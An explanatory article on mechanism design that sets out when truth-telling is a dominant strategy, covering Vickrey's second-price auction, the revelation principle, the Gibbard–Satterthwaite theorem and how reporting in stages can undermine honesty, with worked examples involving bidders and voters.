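# When truth-telling stays a dominant strategy in dynamic mechanisms

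## What does it mean for truth-telling to be a dominant strategy?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set up auctions, elections and similar procedures when the participants know things that the organiser does not. An auctioneer may want an item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their values, so the auctioneer has to ask them. A bidder who knows how her answer will affect the outcome may prefer to misstate her value. One remedy is to choose a procedure that makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that an honest answer never leaves a participant worse off than a dishonest one, whatever the others do.

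When everyone answers once and at the same time, we can check whether truth-telling is a dominant strategy mostly by going through cases. In the same auction or voting rule, truth-telling can stop being dominant if people answer in stages and learn about each other along the way. The same few terms describe both situations, and one auction is enough to introduce most of them.

### Types, rules and mechanisms

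Nora and Felix both want a painting. It is worth 10 to Nora, and Felix does not know that.

A person's *type* is her private information, here mainly her preferences over outcomes. In *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, Wang and Zheng (2025) take a type to stand for a ranking of the possible outcomes that compares any two of them, contains no cycles and may contain ties. In the auction, an outcome consists of the winner and the price the winner pays. Nora ranks "Nora wins at 6" above "Nora wins at 9", and she ranks "Nora wins at 10" level with every outcome in which Felix wins. The number 10 encodes her whole ranking, provided she cares only about whether she gets the painting and what she pays for it.

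A *social choice function*, or *rule* for short, assigns one outcome to every list of types. For example, a rule might give the painting to the person with the higher value, who pays the other person's value, with a coin toss if the values are equal. The rule specifies what should happen for each pair of values, but not how the organiser learns them.

A *mechanism* consists of the available moves, who sees what and when, and the outcome that each course of play produces. It is also called a *game form*, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, described as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". The utilities are absent because they belong to the participants, and the organiser has to settle the procedure before knowing them. A *strategy* is a participant's complete plan for what to do in the mechanism.

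The simplest mechanism for any rule is the *direct mechanism*. Everyone reports a full type once, at the same time, and can misreport it. The organiser applies the rule to the reports as if they were true.

### One bidder, three bids

The direct mechanism for the painting is the sealed-bid second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Nora and Felix each put a bid in an envelope. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid.

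The table compares Nora's gain from an honest bid of 10 with her gain from bidding 7 or 13. Her gain is 10 minus the price if she wins and 0 if she loses.

| Felix's bid | Nora bids 7 | Nora bids 10 | Nora bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 or 0 (coin toss) | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | −3 or 0 (coin toss) |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

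In each row, the entry in the middle column is at least as large as the others. The same holds for bids that are not in the table. If Nora bids more than 10, her result changes only when Felix's bid is between 10 and hers, and then she wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her. If she bids less than 10, her result changes only when Felix's bid is between hers and 10, and then she can miss a purchase she would have been glad to make. If Felix bids exactly 10, winning and losing are equally good for her, so the coin toss does not matter.

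This works because Nora's own bid never sets her price. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls the highest rival bid her *critical value*. If she bids above it, she wins and pays exactly that amount; if she bids below it, she loses. She wants to win when her value exceeds the critical value and to lose when it falls short, and an honest bid achieves both. Felix's bid can also be seen as fixing a menu for Nora. If he bids 8, the menu is "the painting for 8" or "nothing", and her bid only selects one of them. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) uses the general form of this idea, the taxation principle, under which a truthful mechanism offers each participant a menu of prices that depends only on the others' reports and gives her the most profitable item on it.

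In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. If Nora bids 10, she gains nothing even when she wins. She would bid just over 6 if she knew Felix would bid 6, but just over 9 if she knew he would bid 9. Her best bid depends on what she expects Felix to bid, so she has no dominant strategy. In the second-price auction, she doesn't need to guess his bid. Börgers and Li (2018) point out in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* that participants in a dominant-strategy mechanism need not think about the others' motives or even about whether the others are rational.

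The result depends on what Nora wants. Bonanno (2015) notes in *Game Theory* that it fails for a spiteful bidder, who would like a winning rival to pay as much as possible. If Felix bids 12, a spiteful Nora does better by bidding 11 than 10, because Felix then pays 11. In the vocabulary above, a spiteful Nora ranks outcomes differently and therefore has a different type, which the number 10 does not describe. So truth-telling is dominant only relative to a set of types that the organiser is prepared to consider. That set cannot be too broad, because Gibbard proved that if participants may have any preferences at all, only a trivial game form gives each of them a dominant strategy.

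### The formula

Write θᵢ for the type of person i, θ₋ᵢ for the list of everyone else's types, and f for the rule. Then f is *strategy-proof* if, for every person i,

f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) is at least as good for type θᵢ as f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), for all θᵢ, all θᵢ′ and all θ₋ᵢ.

The left side is the outcome when i reports her true type θᵢ. The right side is the outcome when she reports some other type θᵢ′ and nobody else changes their report. Both outcomes are compared using her true preferences. For example, if Felix reports 8, then f(10, 8) is "Nora wins at a price of 8" and f(7, 8) is "Felix wins at a price of 7". If Nora's true type is 10, she prefers the first outcome.

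Strategy-proofness is a property of the rule and dominance is a property of a strategy in a mechanism, but the two are equivalent in the direct mechanism. Each person there moves once, without seeing what the others do, so her strategy is a single report and the others' strategies are a list of reports θ₋ᵢ. Requiring the formula to hold for every θ₋ᵢ therefore covers everything the others could do.

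### "Never worse", or also "sometimes better"?

The phrase "weakly dominant" has two meanings, and the literature is not tidy about them.

In mechanism design, a strategy is dominant if it is never worse than any alternative. Gibbard used the word this way in 1973, defining a player's dominant strategy as one that, whatever anyone else does, "achieves his goals at least as well as would any alternative strategy" (quoted in Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). Much of game theory also requires the strategy to be strictly better than each alternative in at least one case. *A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2016) uses "weakly dominant" in this stricter sense and calls the looser notion "very weakly dominant". In Bonanno's textbook, one strategy "weakly dominates" another only if it is sometimes strictly better, but a "weakly dominant strategy" may tie with some of its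 rivals in every case.

Here "dominant" always has the sense of never worse.

The two senses differ only over ties, which are common. In an example from Bonanno, two companies bid for an oil field in steps of $10 million, the rival wins any tie, and the field is worth $30 million to the first company. Whatever the rival bids, the first company gains the same from bidding $40 million as from honestly bidding $30 million. Both bids are therefore dominant in the loose sense but not in the strict one. A more extreme case is a rule that gives Felix the painting for free, whatever anyone reports. Nora cannot gain by lying, so the rule is strategy-proof. But her honest report is never better than a lie, so truth-telling is not dominant under the strict definition.

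The looser sense also supports the *revelation principle*, the standard result that if some mechanism carries out a rule in dominant strategies, then truth-telling is dominant in the direct mechanism for that rule. *Mechanism Designs for Stochastic Resources for Renewable Energy Integration* (2012) points out that no analogous result holds for the stricter notions. One reason is that the direct mechanism keeps only the moves that some type would have made in the original mechanism, and the only case in which a strategy was strictly better may have involved a move that is dropped.

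The looser sense rules out less. Suppose the painting is worth 6 to Felix, and he bids 20 while Nora bids 0. Felix gets it for nothing and could not do better. Nora could win only by bidding 20 or more and paying 20, so she has no reason to change her bid. The two bids are best replies to each other (a *Nash equilibrium*), and the painting goes to the person who values it less. *Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (2018) notes that the second-price auction has many inefficient equilibria like this one, in addition to the honest one. If honesty were strictly better than every alternative in every case, there could be only one equilibrium. The same paper shows that, in a standard setting where each type is a single number, an arbitrarily small change to a strategy-proof mechanism is enough to make honesty strictly better.

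Such equilibria may not be a practical worry, since both bidders in the example take a pointless risk or give up a possible gain. But once Felix has bid 20, Nora is indifferent among all bids below 20, and her choice among them decides what Felix pays. In a sealed auction, she cannot base that choice on his bid.

### Mechanisms with stages

Now suppose Felix bids first and Nora second. For simplicity, Felix can bid only 5, 8 or 12, and Nora can bid only 7, 10 or 13.

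A *history* is a record of the moves so far, such as "Felix bid 8". Some histories are final, and the mechanism assigns an outcome to each. At the others, a player must move, and what she can do depends on what she knows. An *information set* is a group of histories that a player cannot tell apart when she must act. If the auctioneer keeps Felix's envelope shut, Nora's three histories form one information set. If the auctioneer reads his bid aloud, she has three information sets with one history in each. If she learns only whether he bid more than 10, she has two information sets, one with the histories "5" and "8" and the other with "12".

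A player's strategy specifies an action at each of her information sets. Nora has the same three bids in each version, but the more she learns about his bid, the more ways she can make hers depend on it. She has 3 strategies with the envelope shut, 3 × 3 = 9 with the partial announcement, and 27 with the open bid.

Wang and Zheng, like most of the literature, also assume *perfect recall*, which means that a player never forgets anything she has known or done. Without that assumption, Nora might reach a second move unsure whether she had already made her first.

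A strategy includes a player's choices even at points that play never reaches. Consider an auction in which the price rises one unit at a time and Nora says "stay" or "leave" at each step. A plan to leave at 6 must still include a choice at 9, although she will never face that choice if she follows the plan. These choices matter because dominance involves comparing different courses of play. To tell whether Felix does better with one opening bid than with another, we need to know how Nora would respond to each, even though only one of those responses will happen.

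The definition of dominance stays the same when strategies are understood this way. A strategy is dominant for a type if, whatever strategies the others use, its outcome is at least as good for that type as the outcome of any other strategy. But the others' strategies now include plans that react to what a person does, which is why honest reporting can stop being dominant when people report in turn.

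### Ex post equilibrium

A weaker guarantee than dominance is common in the literature on mechanisms with stages. Strategies form an *ex post equilibrium* if, for every list of types, each person's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. If everyone follows these strategies, nobody would regret hers on learning the others' types. As with dominance, nobody needs to estimate how likely those types are. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only when the others follow their equilibrium strategies, whereas a dominant strategy is a best reply to anything they could do.

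Dominant strategies therefore form an ex post equilibrium, as stated in the lecture chapter *Pre-Bayesian Games*. The reverse is not true in general, but it holds for honest reports in a direct mechanism if people have *private values*, meaning that each person's ranking of outcomes depends only on her own type.

Suppose Felix's possible values are 5, 8 and 12. For honesty to be an ex post equilibrium, Nora's honest bid must be a best reply to each of these bids when Felix is telling the truth. For honesty to be dominant, her honest bid must be a best reply to each of them whether or not he is telling the truth. Both conditions require the same three comparisons, because any lie Felix could tell is a bid that another type of his would make honestly, and Nora's preferences do not depend on his type. In the general notation, both conditions become the formula for strategy-proofness.

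Without private values, honesty can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy. Suppose the painting may be a forgery and only Felix has an expert's opinion. Its worth to Nora then depends on his type as well as hers. A mechanism that calculates her value from both reports can make honesty best for each of them as long as the other is honest. But if Felix falsely vouches for the painting, the mechanism may sell Nora a forgery at the price of an original, and she would have done better to understate her interest.

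The coincidence is also limited to the honest strategies. If nobody's value exceeds 20, then "Felix always bids 20, Nora always bids 0" is an ex post equilibrium of the second-price auction, because neither can gain by bidding differently, whatever their values are. But Nora's bid of 0 is not dominant. If Felix bid 5 and she valued the painting at more than 5, she would miss a chance to buy it at a profit. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) examines such additional equilibria for a broad family of mechanisms that includes Vickrey's auction.

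## What did Gibbard prove in 1973, and does it cover mechanisms with several stages?

Gibbard's 1973 paper proves an impossibility theorem. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, only a dictatorial mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy. One step in the proof is a short argument that establishes the revelation principle, which may be why people often confuse the two results.

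### The revelation argument

Suppose Nora and Felix compete for the painting in a rising-price auction. Whoever stays longer wins and pays the price at which the other left. Nora's dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches her value of 10.

The organiser could instead ask Nora for her value and have a clerk bid for her until the price reaches that number. If she falsely reports 7, the clerk leaves at 7. But Nora could have left at 7 in the original auction too, and that was never better than leaving at 10, so she gains nothing by lying.

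In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) prove the general version in a few lines. The outcome of the original mechanism is g(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) when person i uses strategy sᵢ and the others use s₋ᵢ, and dᵢ(θᵢ) is a strategy that is dominant for type θᵢ.

1. The organiser sets up a direct mechanism h. He collects a report from each person and then plays the dominant strategy of the reported type for her, so h(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = g(dᵢ(θᵢ), d₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)).
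2. Because dᵢ(θᵢ) is dominant in the original mechanism, type θᵢ finds g(dᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ) at least as good as g(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), for all sᵢ and all s₋ᵢ.
3. This remains true if sᵢ happens to be dᵢ(θᵢ′), the dominant strategy of some other type, and s₋ᵢ happens to be d₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ).
4. With those substitutions, line 2 becomes: type θᵢ finds h(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) at least as good as h(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ).

Line 4 is the formula for strategy-proofness. A false report amounts to playing another type's strategy, which was already available in the original mechanism.

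The argument is mainly useful for showing that a rule cannot be implemented in dominant strategies. If truth-telling is not a dominant strategy in the rule's direct mechanism, no other mechanism can implement the rule that way either.

Line 3 also drops many cases. Line 2 holds whatever the other players do, while line 4 covers only the cases in which each of them plays the dominant strategy of some type.

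### Unwanted dominant strategies

The argument shows that honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, but the mechanism may have other dominant strategies, which can lead to bad outcomes.

Mizukami and Wakayama (2006), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, give an example with two traders and two goods. The first trader starts with 6 units of good A and 4 of good B, and the second starts with 4 and 6. Each trader has two possible types. If both report the type that is willing to trade, the rule swaps two units of A for two units of B. Otherwise both keep what they have. The first trader, if willing, strictly prefers the swap. The second trader, if willing, is indifferent, so he loses nothing by reporting the unwilling type, whatever the first trader reports. This lie is therefore a dominant strategy for him. If he tells it, the swap doesn't happen, and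 a willing first trader is worse off.

Mizukami and Wakayama repair the example by giving the first trader a third move, which neither of her types would ever choose and which a direct mechanism could not include. If she did choose it, the second trader would get a worse bundle by lying than by telling the truth. His lie is therefore no longer dominant, and the swap goes ahead.

How much this matters depends on how people choose when they have several dominant strategies. Dasgupta and colleagues, who noticed the problem in 1979, thought it reasonable to suppose that people will pick the honest one. Mizukami and Wakayama are less confident, and cite experiments in which people with nothing at stake chose the spiteful option. Both papers show that the problem disappears if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. That assumption is plausible for an election with a few candidates, but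 not for an auction, where a losing bidder may well not care what the winner pays.

### The impossibility theorem

A player is a *dictator* if, for every possible outcome, she has a strategy that guarantees it whatever the others do. Gibbard called a game form *straightforward* if every player has a dominant strategy for each way she might rank the outcomes. According to Vlek's summary, Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

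The theorem applies only to game forms in which chance plays no role. Its converse is false, since a dictatorial game form need not be straightforward. Suppose Nora may name the winner of an election or abstain, in which case the others hold a points vote. Nora is a dictator, but the others still face the usual tactical problems of a points vote.

Gibbard's proof goes through Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result. As Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, explains, Arrow considered methods that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking of all the alternatives, whereas a group often needs to pick only one. Arrow asked for four things:

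- The method works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each individual orders x and y.
- There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

With three or more alternatives, no method satisfies all four. To use this result, Gibbard had to construct a collective ranking from a game form, which yields only one outcome.

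Gibbard began with the revelation argument. For each player and each ranking, he chose a dominant strategy. He then defined v as the voting rule that takes the rankings people submit and gives the outcome when everyone plays the strategy chosen for their ranking. This rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by submitting a false ranking.

Next, he used v to compare outcomes two at a time. To compare x with y, he moved both to the top of everyone's ballot, keeping each person's own order between them, and put all the other outcomes below in the same fixed order for everyone. The fixed order also settled any ties. He then applied v to these altered ballots and ranked whichever of x and y won above the other in the collective ranking.

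The remaining step is to check that this ranking meets Arrow's conditions. The third condition follows immediately, because the only information in the altered ballots is how each person orders x and y.

For the second, we need to know that x wins whenever everyone puts it first. Suppose x loses for some list of ballots that all put it first. Since x is a possible outcome, v selects x for some other list. We replace the original ballots with those, one person at a time, until the outcome first changes to x. The person whose ballot we just replaced had x at the top of her original ballot, so if that ballot was honest, she has gained by lying. This contradicts the fact that v is strategy-proof. A similar replacement shows that if everyone puts x and y in the top two places, one of them wins.

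The collective ranking must also be free of cycles, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. Suppose all voters move these three outcomes to the top of their ballots, and x wins. The voters then drop z back among the other outcomes, one ballot at a time. If one of these changes switched the outcome from x to some other outcome w, strategy-proofness would require the old ballot to rank x above w and the new ballot to rank w above x. This is impossible, because only z has moved, and it has moved down. So x still wins when only x and y are at the top, which means that x ranks above y. By the same reasoning, x ranks above z. Whichever of the three outcomes wins therefore ranks above the other two, which rules out a cycle.

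So the collective ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, and by Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator. If the dictator is Nora, then v always selects her favourite outcome.

It remains to show that the others cannot stop Nora in the original game form by using strategies that are not dominant for anybody. Suppose she plays the chosen strategy for someone who likes x best, and the others respond with plans that together produce some other outcome w. If we replace Felix's plan with the chosen dominant strategy for someone who likes w best, the outcome must still be w, because a dominant strategy does at least as well as the plan it replaces. We can then replace everyone else's plan in the same way, and the outcome stays w. But now all the players are using chosen dominant strategies, so the outcome should be Nora's favourite, x, which is a contradiction. Nora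 can therefore force x whatever the others do, even when their plans react to hers.

### Satterthwaite's theorem about voting rules

The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same conclusion independently in his 1973 PhD thesis and a 1975 article. He considered committees whose members rank the alternatives without ties. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, states the result that if at least three alternatives can win, a voting procedure is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

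Satterthwaite's proof, which does not rely on Arrow's theorem, starts with one voter and three alternatives, then adds voters one at a time. Each new voter can rank the three alternatives in six ways, and fixing any one of these rankings gives a voting procedure for the earlier voters. All six procedures must be strategy-proof, so the earlier steps have already established what forms they can take. Satterthwaite then eliminates the combinations that the new voter could manipulate, and extends the result to more than three alternatives.

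The name "Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem" usually refers to this statement about voting rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, notes that it holds whether or not ballots let voters express indifference. Gibbard's 1973 theorem is broader because it covers game forms, where a strategy can be a ballot, a bid, a message or a plan for a whole series of moves.

### Why stages offer no way out

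A game form is a function that takes one strategy from each player and returns an outcome. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, considers it the appropriate representation of both voting procedures and whole constitutions. The definition does not require the players to move at the same time. Vlek's summary describes the strategies as "contingency plans for action", a description that also fits plans for games with several stages.

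We can therefore write any mechanism with stages as a one-shot table. In the auction where Felix bids aloud before Nora, he has 3 strategies and she has 27, so the table has 81 cells, each containing the outcome of one pair of plans. Felix and Nora could each hand the organiser a plan in a sealed envelope instead of attending the auction, and he could look up the result.

A strategy is dominant in the auction if and only if it is dominant in the table, because dominance depends on comparing the same outcomes in both. Gibbard's theorem applies to the table, so it also applies to the mechanism with stages, regardless of how many rounds there are or what people learn between them. The theorem also covers gradual mechanisms, in which people report ever narrower sets of types.

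A vote in two rounds shows what this means in practice. Nora, Felix and their colleague Ines must choose x, y or z. They first vote between x and y, and then between the winner and z, with a simple majority deciding each round. From best to worst, their preferences are:

- Nora: x, y, z
- Felix: y, z, x
- Ines: z, x, y

Suppose everyone votes sincerely. In the first round, Nora and Ines vote for x, which beats y by two votes to one. In the second, Felix and Ines vote for z, which beats x by two to one, so Nora gets her last choice.

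If Nora instead votes for y in the first round, her vote and Felix's are enough for y to win that round. In the second round, they both prefer y to z, so y wins again. By voting against her favourite in the first round, Nora gets her second choice instead of her last.

Voting for y at the start is not dominant for Nora either. Suppose Felix's preferences are y, x, z instead, so he would support x against z. Then x wins both rounds if Nora votes for it at the start, while the outcome is again y if she starts with y.

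| Felix's vote if x meets z | Result if Nora starts with x | Result if Nora starts with y |
|---|---|---|
| for z | z | y |
| for x | x | y |

In the table, Nora is assumed to vote in the second round for whichever option she prefers. No other second-round plan helps, because in the first row starting with x leads to z whatever she does later, and in the second row starting with y can never lead to x. So Nora has no dominant strategy, because her best first vote depends on what Felix would do in a second round that may never take place.

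If the organiser announces only who won the first round, and we ignore differences between plans that could never show up in play, each voter's plan consists of a vote between x and y, a vote to cast if x survives and a vote to cast if y survives. Each voter therefore has 8 plans, and the table has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 cells. Three outcomes are possible, and nobody is a dictator because any two voters can outvote the third. Gibbard's theorem therefore implies that, for at least one voter, there are preferences for which no plan is dominant.

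Collapsing the two rounds into a single report would not help, because the rule itself is not strategy-proof. If all three submit rankings and the organiser works out the sincere votes for them, Nora gets z if she reports honestly but y if she reports y, x, z.

The example also gives Felix a reason to mislead Nora. If his true preferences are y, x, z, he would like her to start with y, and she will do so if she believes that he would support z against x. Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, show that this is a general hazard. Under every non-dictatorial voting procedure, some voters must take account of what they believe about the others, and anyone who has to rely on beliefs can be the victim of false ones. (Like Gibbard's theorem, this applies when there are at least three possible outcomes.)

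### Where strategy-proof rules do exist

The theorem leaves room for strategy-proof rules wherever one of its assumptions fails.

The organiser could also use chance, for example by drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice. Honesty is dominant, since a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn. He could also draw two alternatives at random and let a majority decide between them. Gibbard (1977) proved that on ranked ballots without ties, every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of schemes in which either one voter has all the influence or only two alternatives can win. He thought such schemes unattractive. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proves a corresponding result for game forms with finitely many strategies, so adding chance to a mechanism with stages does not achieve much more.

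If there are only two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof without any randomness, because voting for the outcome one likes less can only help it win. The same is true if one outcome needs two thirds of the votes. But not every rule with two outcomes is strategy-proof. If a committee paints its shed red only when an odd number of members vote for red, a member who wants red has to vote against it whenever an odd number of the others vote for it.

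The other ways around Gibbard's theorem limit the preferences that people may have. Suppose a group is choosing a room temperature, and each person likes a temperature less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. If the organiser picks the median of the reported ideals, reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the room is set to 20. The person who wants 23 changes nothing by reporting 30, and if she reports less than 20, she makes the room colder.

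Limits of this kind also make majority voting strategy-proof. The preferences in the two-round vote form a cycle in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so no option beats both of the others. When preferences rule out such cycles, majority voting has a definite winner and gives nobody a reason to misreport. Dasgupta and Maskin later showed that it is the only voting rule that is strategy-proof and also meets a list of other standard requirements, such as treating all voters and all candidates alike.

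Money transfers are a third case. In the second-price auction, the organiser assumes that everyone would rather pay less and that nobody cares what the others pay. These assumptions exclude most of the rankings that Gibbard's theorem allows, including those of a spiteful bidder. Dasgupta and colleagues cite work from the 1970s by Clarke, Groves and others that uses payments in the same way to decide on public goods.

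Private objects are similar. Suppose Nora chooses one of three paintings to keep, and then Felix chooses one of the other two. Each does best by taking the available painting they like most. Nora goes first, but she is not a dictator, because she doesn't control which of the remaining paintings Felix gets. The procedure works because Nora cares only about her own painting. If she also cared which one Felix got, she might pick a painting just to keep it from him.

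Even when people have selfish preferences, a strategy-proof rule may have to be dictatorial. Dasgupta and colleagues consider people who trade fixed stocks of two or more divisible goods, where each person cares only about her own bundle and always wants more of every good. They prove that if a rule is strategy-proof and its outcomes can never be improved for everyone, one person must receive everything. Their result strengthens an earlier one by Leonid Hurwicz.

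### The argument does not run backwards

Adding stages to a mechanism cannot avoid the impossibility theorem. If a mechanism with stages implemented an acceptable rule and gave everyone a dominant strategy, we could use the revelation argument to convert it into a strategy-proof direct mechanism for the same rule, which is impossible where no acceptable rule is strategy-proof.

Honesty need not be dominant in every mechanism that carries out a strategy-proof rule. Dominance in the original mechanism (line 2 of the revelation argument) implies that the rule is strategy-proof (line 4), but the converse fails because line 4 covers only a few of the cases in line 2.

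In the auction where Nora hears Felix's bid before making her own, she has 27 possible plans. If her possible values are 7, 10 and 13, three of those plans are honest: "always bid 7", "always bid 10" and "always bid 13". Because the second-price rule is strategy-proof, Felix's honest bid is a best reply to each of these three. For his honest bid to be dominant in the auction with stages, it must also be a best reply to the other 24, in which Nora's bid depends on his.

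## Why can truth-telling stop being dominant when people report in turn?

Of the 24 plans in which Nora's bid depends on Felix's, 12 give him a reason to lie. One of them is "bid 7 if he bids 8, and 13 otherwise". Suppose the painting is worth 12 to Felix. If he bids 12, Nora bids 13 and he gets nothing. If he bids 8, she bids 7, so he wins at a price of 7 and gains 5.

This plan and five others give Felix a reason to bid below his value when it is 12, and the other six give him a reason to bid above his value when it is 8. For example, suppose Nora bids 7 if Felix bids 12, and 10 if he bids anything else. When his value is 8, he can win at a profit only by bidding 12.

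The rule is the same as in the sealed auction, but Nora has 27 strategies instead of 3. The gap grows quickly with the number of possible bids. If both bidders can bid any whole number from 1 to 10, Nora has 10 strategies in the sealed auction and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, in the open auction.

### An open first bid

Wang and Zheng use an auction of this kind to introduce the problem. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Felix, who bids first, and any whole number is a possible bid. Nora plans to bid 11 if he bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. If Felix honestly bids 10, Nora outbids him and he gains 0. If he bids 9, she bids 0, so he gets the painting for free and gains 10.

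Nora can also let Felix win the painting but make him pay more if he bids honestly. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives an example in which the later bidders bid 9 if the first bidder bids 10, and 0 otherwise. Felix then wins with an honest bid of 10 but pays 9, gaining 1. If he bids 11, he pays nothing and gains 10.

In the sealed auction, honesty was dominant because a bidder's own bid never affected her price. In the open auction, Felix still pays Nora's bid if he wins, but her bid can now depend on his, so he can influence his own price. Under her first plan, he faces the menu "the painting for 11, or nothing" if he bids 10, and "the painting for 0, or nothing" if he bids 9.

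Nora still has an incentive to be honest, because Felix's bid is fixed by the time she moves and nobody bids after her. Bidding her value is therefore a best reply to anything he has done. But showing her Felix's bid undermines his incentive to be honest, because she can now react to it. The same can happen in a rising-price auction if ties are possible and one bidder sees whether another has just agreed to the current price.

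### Choosing paintings in the wrong order

The second example, from an earlier version of Wang and Zheng's paper, involves no money. Three paintings, a, b and c, go to Nora, Felix and Ines. Nora gets her favourite, Felix gets whichever of the other two he prefers, and Ines gets the last one. Economists call this rule a *serial dictatorship*, and it is strategy-proof.

Suppose the organiser asks Felix first. He submits a full ranking, and Nora learns only whether he put painting a at the top. She then chooses a painting. She plans to take a if he ranked it first and b if he did not.

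Felix's true ranking is a, b, c. If he reports it, Nora takes a and he gets b. If he instead reports b, a, c, Nora takes b and he gets a. Wang and Zheng conclude that truth-telling is not dominant in this mechanism, even though Nora learns only the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The organiser can avoid the problem by asking people in the order in which they choose. Nora picks from all three paintings, and then Felix picks from the other two. He can still react to her choice, but he can't take her painting, so nothing he does can make her regret choosing honestly. His reaction can affect only Ines, who reports nothing. Honesty is therefore dominant again, although Felix now learns exactly what Nora chose.

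### A public vote

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof when people vote in secret. Suppose instead that Nora, Felix and Ines vote aloud, in that order, on whether to adopt x or y. Nora prefers x. Felix and Ines both plan to vote against whatever she votes for.

If Nora votes for x, the outcome she prefers, the others vote for y and y wins. If she votes for y, they vote for x and x wins, so voting honestly is not a dominant strategy for her.

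This example works only if both Felix and Ines react to earlier votes. If Felix opposes Nora but Ines has already settled on her vote, Nora's and Felix's votes cancel out and Ines decides the result. Nora then loses nothing by voting honestly. Honesty stays dominant for all three if the organiser lets Felix hear Nora's vote but keeps Ines from learning anything about either vote.

### Information that does no harm

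*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) gives two informal conditions under which an observer's reaction can stop truth-telling from being dominant. The observer must learn something about the other person's type, and she must have one response that is good for that person and one that is bad.

They also describe a mechanism in which the observer learns a lot but cannot exploit it. In a small version, Felix and Nora divide four paintings, two each. Felix values one pair, say a and b, at 4 and the other two paintings together at 1. Any other pair is worth nothing to him. For each way to split the paintings into two pairs, Nora wants one pair and has no use for the other.

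If Felix names his favourite pair and Nora then chooses, she can take whichever pair he names. If she does, he is better off naming c and d, so that she leaves him a and b. The organiser can avoid this problem by asking Felix only how to split the paintings into pairs, not which pair he prefers. An honest answer then gives him 4 or 1, depending on Nora's choice, and any other split gives him 0. Honesty is therefore dominant, even though Nora learns which split he cares about.

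### Honesty remains an equilibrium

In the auction, the choice of paintings and the vote, honesty fails only against people whose reports depend on what they have seen. Honest people's reports don't depend on this, so if everyone except person i tells the truth, they report θ₋ᵢ whatever she does. She gets f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) by being honest and f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) by reporting θᵢ′. Strategy-proofness means that the honest outcome is at least as good for her, so honesty is an ex post equilibrium.

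It is easy to check this in each example:

- If the painting is worth 8 to Nora and she is honest, she bids 8 whether Felix bids 9 or 10. He wins at 8 either way.
- If Nora takes her favourite painting regardless of Felix's ranking, he gets the better of the other two by reporting honestly.
- If Felix and Ines vote sincerely, Nora's vote matters only when they disagree, and then the option she votes for wins.

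In a direct mechanism with private values, this would be enough to make honesty dominant, because any lie the others tell is a report that some other type would make honestly. That argument breaks down when people report in turn. No type of Nora would honestly bid 11 against 10 and 0 against everything else. (As-if dominance, a guarantee between ex post equilibrium and dominance, allows the others to deviate only in ways that depend on their own types.)

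The equilibrium can still be useful to an organiser who cannot keep bids secret. In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025) show that an ex post equilibrium without randomised strategies always remains an equilibrium even when some players may see others' moves before making their own. Honest bidding in the second-price auction is one example.

The first-price auction lacks this protection. In their example, two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Without a leak, each bids half her value and the seller expects to receive 1/3. If the second bidder sees the first bid, she can match it and win the tie whenever her value is at least that high. The first bidder still bids half her value, which is now always the price, so expected revenue falls to 1/4. The painting also sometimes goes to the person who values it less.

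### Are harmful reactions irrational?

Nora's plan to bid 11 against 10 looks perverse, because if the painting is worth 8 to her, she pays 10 for it just to stop Felix from having it. Rubinstein and colleagues call strategies like this "crazy", and Dobzinski and colleagues call them "unreasonable". An ex post equilibrium might be enough of a guarantee for an organiser if lying could beat truth-telling only when others were willing to hurt themselves to punish someone.

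But a person may lose nothing by reacting harmfully. Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, consider a last bidder who bids her true value unless an earlier bid exceeds it, in which case she gives up and bids 0. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Nora and 8 to Felix. If he bids 8, she bids 10 and wins. If he bids 11, she gives up, and he gets the painting for free. Nora would have gained nothing by bidding honestly against 11, so giving up is no worse for her.

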